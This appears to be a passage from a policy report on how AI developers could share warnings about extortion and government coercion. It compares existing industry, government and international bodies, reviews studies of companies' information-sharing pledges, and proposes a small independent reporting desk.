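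Two other international arrangements deal with coercion itself, but they protect countries rather than companies. One is the Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion, which the G7, a group of seven large democracies and the EU, set up in 2023 with a promise of "early warning and rapid information sharing". The platform meets in private, so outsiders cannot judge its record. A company would have to persuade its own government to raise its case, which is a problem when that government is making the threat.

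The EU's anti-coercion instrument, the 2023 regulation on foreign states that use trade or investment as a threat, is too slow for most threats against companies. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member states then normally have eight weeks to decide whether it is coercion. The usual remedies, such as tariffs and limits on public contracts, are of little use against a gang.

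Its voting rule is more useful as a model. The member states decide by qualified majority, and at least four of them must object to block a decision. A coercer therefore can't stop a joint response by winning over a single country, as it could under a unanimity rule. An industry body could copy this by letting two-thirds of its members issue a warning in its name. The instrument also settles in advance who investigates, who decides and what the response may be, so nobody has to argue about these during the crisis.

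In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries in a dispute over Greenland, singling out some EU members. France's president urged the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, but Trump dropped the threat within days. The prospect of a joint response may have contributed to his decision, though nobody can say how much.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the newest of these arrangements and the only one that companies and governments have signed together. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A failed extortion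 attempt also may not count as a serious incident. The signatories could still make the promise useful with little effort if each published a phone number and they all agreed that a threat with a deadline counts as a serious incident.

### How the bodies compare

| Body | Reports at any hour | Can check a threat | Can warn others without naming the source | Crosses borders | Works if a member government is the coercer |
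|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Not known | Partly, through members' experts | Yes, but with only six members | Barely; all members are American | Perhaps; no government belongs |
| CISA | Yes | Yes, for hacks | Yes | Through foreign partners | No |
| Planned AI-ISAC | Undecided | Probably | Probably | Undecided | Unlikely |
| Gold Eagle | Not known | Yes, for software flaws | For flaws only | Not its purpose | No |
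| ANCHOR-CI | No | No | Not its purpose | No | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not known | Yes, for stolen models | Not its usual role | Through the network of institutes | No |
| UK AISI | Not known | Yes, for AI systems | Probably | Partly | Only if the coercer is not Britain |
| EU AI Office | Not known | Yes, slowly | Not its usual role | Within the EU | Only if the coercer is outside the EU |
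| G7 platform | Not known | Through governments | Among governments | Yes | No |
| EU anti-coercion instrument | No | Yes, in months | Possibly | Yes | Only if the coercer is outside the EU |
| Paris Call | Not known | No | Promised alerts, no known procedure | Yes | Untested |

Most of these bodies could easily fix their "not known" entries by hiring night staff. The last column depends on how a body is designed, and even good staff cannot make a government office a safe place to report its own government. For example, Anthropic could hardly have taken its dispute with the Pentagon to Gold Eagle, which the Pentagon helps to run.

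The Forum has a different weakness in such a case, because a developer that asks it for help against a customer may be asking the companies that will get the contract instead. Google and OpenAI, which are Forum members, were negotiating with the Pentagon while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms.

### What developers have promised and done

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary pledges from leading AI companies, including one to share information about risks with one another and with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well 16 companies had kept the pledges by the end of 2024. The researchers turned the text of the pledges into 30 yes-or-no tests, four of them about information sharing, and accepted only evidence that the companies had published.

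| Test | Companies that passed (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 |

All 16 passed the easiest test by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the last test, because they had agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

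These figures are a minimum because secret sharing leaves no public evidence, and they predate the Forum's agreement. They still show that joining a group is a poor measure of whether a company shares information. Wang and colleagues also found that only Anthropic had publicly described a program to detect insider threats. A company without such a program might not learn that someone is blackmailing one of its engineers.

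*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, including sharing information with peers and governments. The scores measure what the companies promised in writing, not what they did. On information sharing, Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90%, Amazon 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. Seven of the 12 scored 25% or less.

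OpenAI scored 10% because its policy did not specify what it would share, although Wang and colleagues had ranked it first overall for keeping its pledges. The two results are compatible because a company can share a lot without promising to. But without a promise, other developers can't count on hearing from it in a crisis.

Even the high scores are only partly relevant to coercion. Anthropic's promises mainly concern dangerous abilities in its own models, while G42 and Amazon promise to share information about threats. Companies can also weaken their promises. In February 2025, xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August its policy was only that it "may notify" them.

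### Proposals for a developer-focused center

Several researchers propose an ISAC designed for AI developers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that the one in the AI Action Plan would serve companies that use AI in critical infrastructure but leave out those that build the most advanced models. Their version would include five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the large cloud companies, and the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

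Under Banerjee and Aarne's plan, companies would report incidents, new methods of attack and early signs of a coordinated campaign, and the agencies would tell them which groups were attacking the industry and how. This could help the target of a threat, because an agency may know whether the sender is a serious gang or a teenager with a list of stolen passwords. The plan is about sabotage of AI models, however, and doesn't mention ransom demands or pressure from the government.

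For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of improving AI security. The respondents ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper proposes a dedicated organization that would collect near-misses as well as incidents, give members different levels of access, and charge fees. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, but Irregular has less to gain from a sharing center than from some of the paper's other recommendations.

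Meserole argues against creating a new body. He told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting from scratch, and that channels should carry a few important signals instead of a large volume of data. He has an interest in this position, since the Forum he directs is one of the existing channels. But the slow progress of the AI-ISAC supports his argument, and a company that receives a threat would rather call someone it knows. The argument is weaker for companies such as Mistral that are outside the existing channels.

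The Internet Governance Project, the research group that criticized the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, objects to government clearinghouses in general, partly because it says they work badly. It cites the fall in participation since 2020 and points out that the government's automated feed often lacks the context recipients need to act safely, so many ignore it. Federal agencies are also reluctant to contribute, and by 2024 only 18 took part.

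The order that created the clearinghouse also set up an officially voluntary process in which developers may give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The Internet Governance Project also thinks this process will give officials more power, because companies will feel pressured to take part and officials will gain insight into private models and a say over who gets them first.

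The Internet Governance Project's criticism of the automated feed applies only partly to threats. The feed distributes huge numbers of technical clues, while a center for AI developers might handle a few dozen reports a year, and a person could read and explain each one. The group's preferred alternative doesn't suit threats well either. It praises Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to a powerful model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. That works without a central office because each company can do it alone, but a company that receives a threat can't find out on its own what the coercer has told the others.

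The concern about power is more serious, and it is stronger for coercion than for software flaws. Officials who read extortion reports learn which companies give in, how quickly, and over what, which is more sensitive than learning where software is weak. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and it later lifted the controls. A company that has been through this might reasonably not want the same government to know what the company most fears losing.

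### Government, industry or an independent intermediary

Only a government hub can trace a sender, arrest a suspect, ask a foreign police force for help and draw on secret intelligence. If a gang has stolen model weights, these powers matter more than anything a rival could offer. But companies will tell the hub less if the same government can punish them, and the hub can't help when the government itself is threatening a company.

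An industry hub has the relevant technical knowledge and can act without waiting for an official's approval. Its members can check within minutes whether a coercer's claims about them are true. But they are also competitors, so the victim has to trust its rivals with evidence of its own weakness. If the hub includes only the largest American companies, a coercer can approach the smaller ones first.

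An independent intermediary would take reports from companies and decide with them who else should be told. American aviation has used one since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration wanted pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA, which had no power to punish them, agreed to receive the reports and remove the names before sharing what it learned. The system has since received about two million reports.

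The comparison is limited because pilots mostly report errors that investigators can study for months, while extortion reports need an answer the same day. NASA also does not promise confidentiality for reports of crimes or accidents, and most extortion reports describe a crime, though one committed by someone other than the reporter. An intermediary for AI developers would have to persuade many victims to let it call the police.

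It would also be easier to attack than a government agency, and a court could still order it to hand over its files. It could limit the damage by deleting the evidence after checking it and keeping only the sender's details, the demand and the outcome. A second office in another country would help if one government tried to silence it, although staff in the first country would still have to obey that country's courts.

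The best arrangement is probably a small independent desk that works with the existing bodies. Any developer or major supplier could call it, including those outside the Forum. The desk would pass criminal threats to the police with the company's consent, and warn other likely targets through the Forum or directly. If a government made the threat, the desk would not tell any officials unless the company asked. It could put the company in touch with an outside lawyer and, where the law allowed, ask the other developers whether they had received the same demand.

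Five duty officers at $250,000 each would cost $1.25 million a year, or $125,000 for each of ten developers. Lawyers, offices and security would raise the total, perhaps to several times that, but it would still be small compared with what these companies spend on a single model. The developers should pay equal shares in advance, so that no company can threaten to withdraw its money when it dislikes a warning. If governments contribute, several should do so, and none should pay so much that its withdrawal would close the desk.

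The developers could test the sharing before paying for a body to coordinate it. One of them could invent a threat, send it to a counterpart at another company late on a Saturday night, and time how long the other developers take to hear about it. They should then repeat the test with an official as the imaginary coercer, since a system that passed the first time may well fail in that case.
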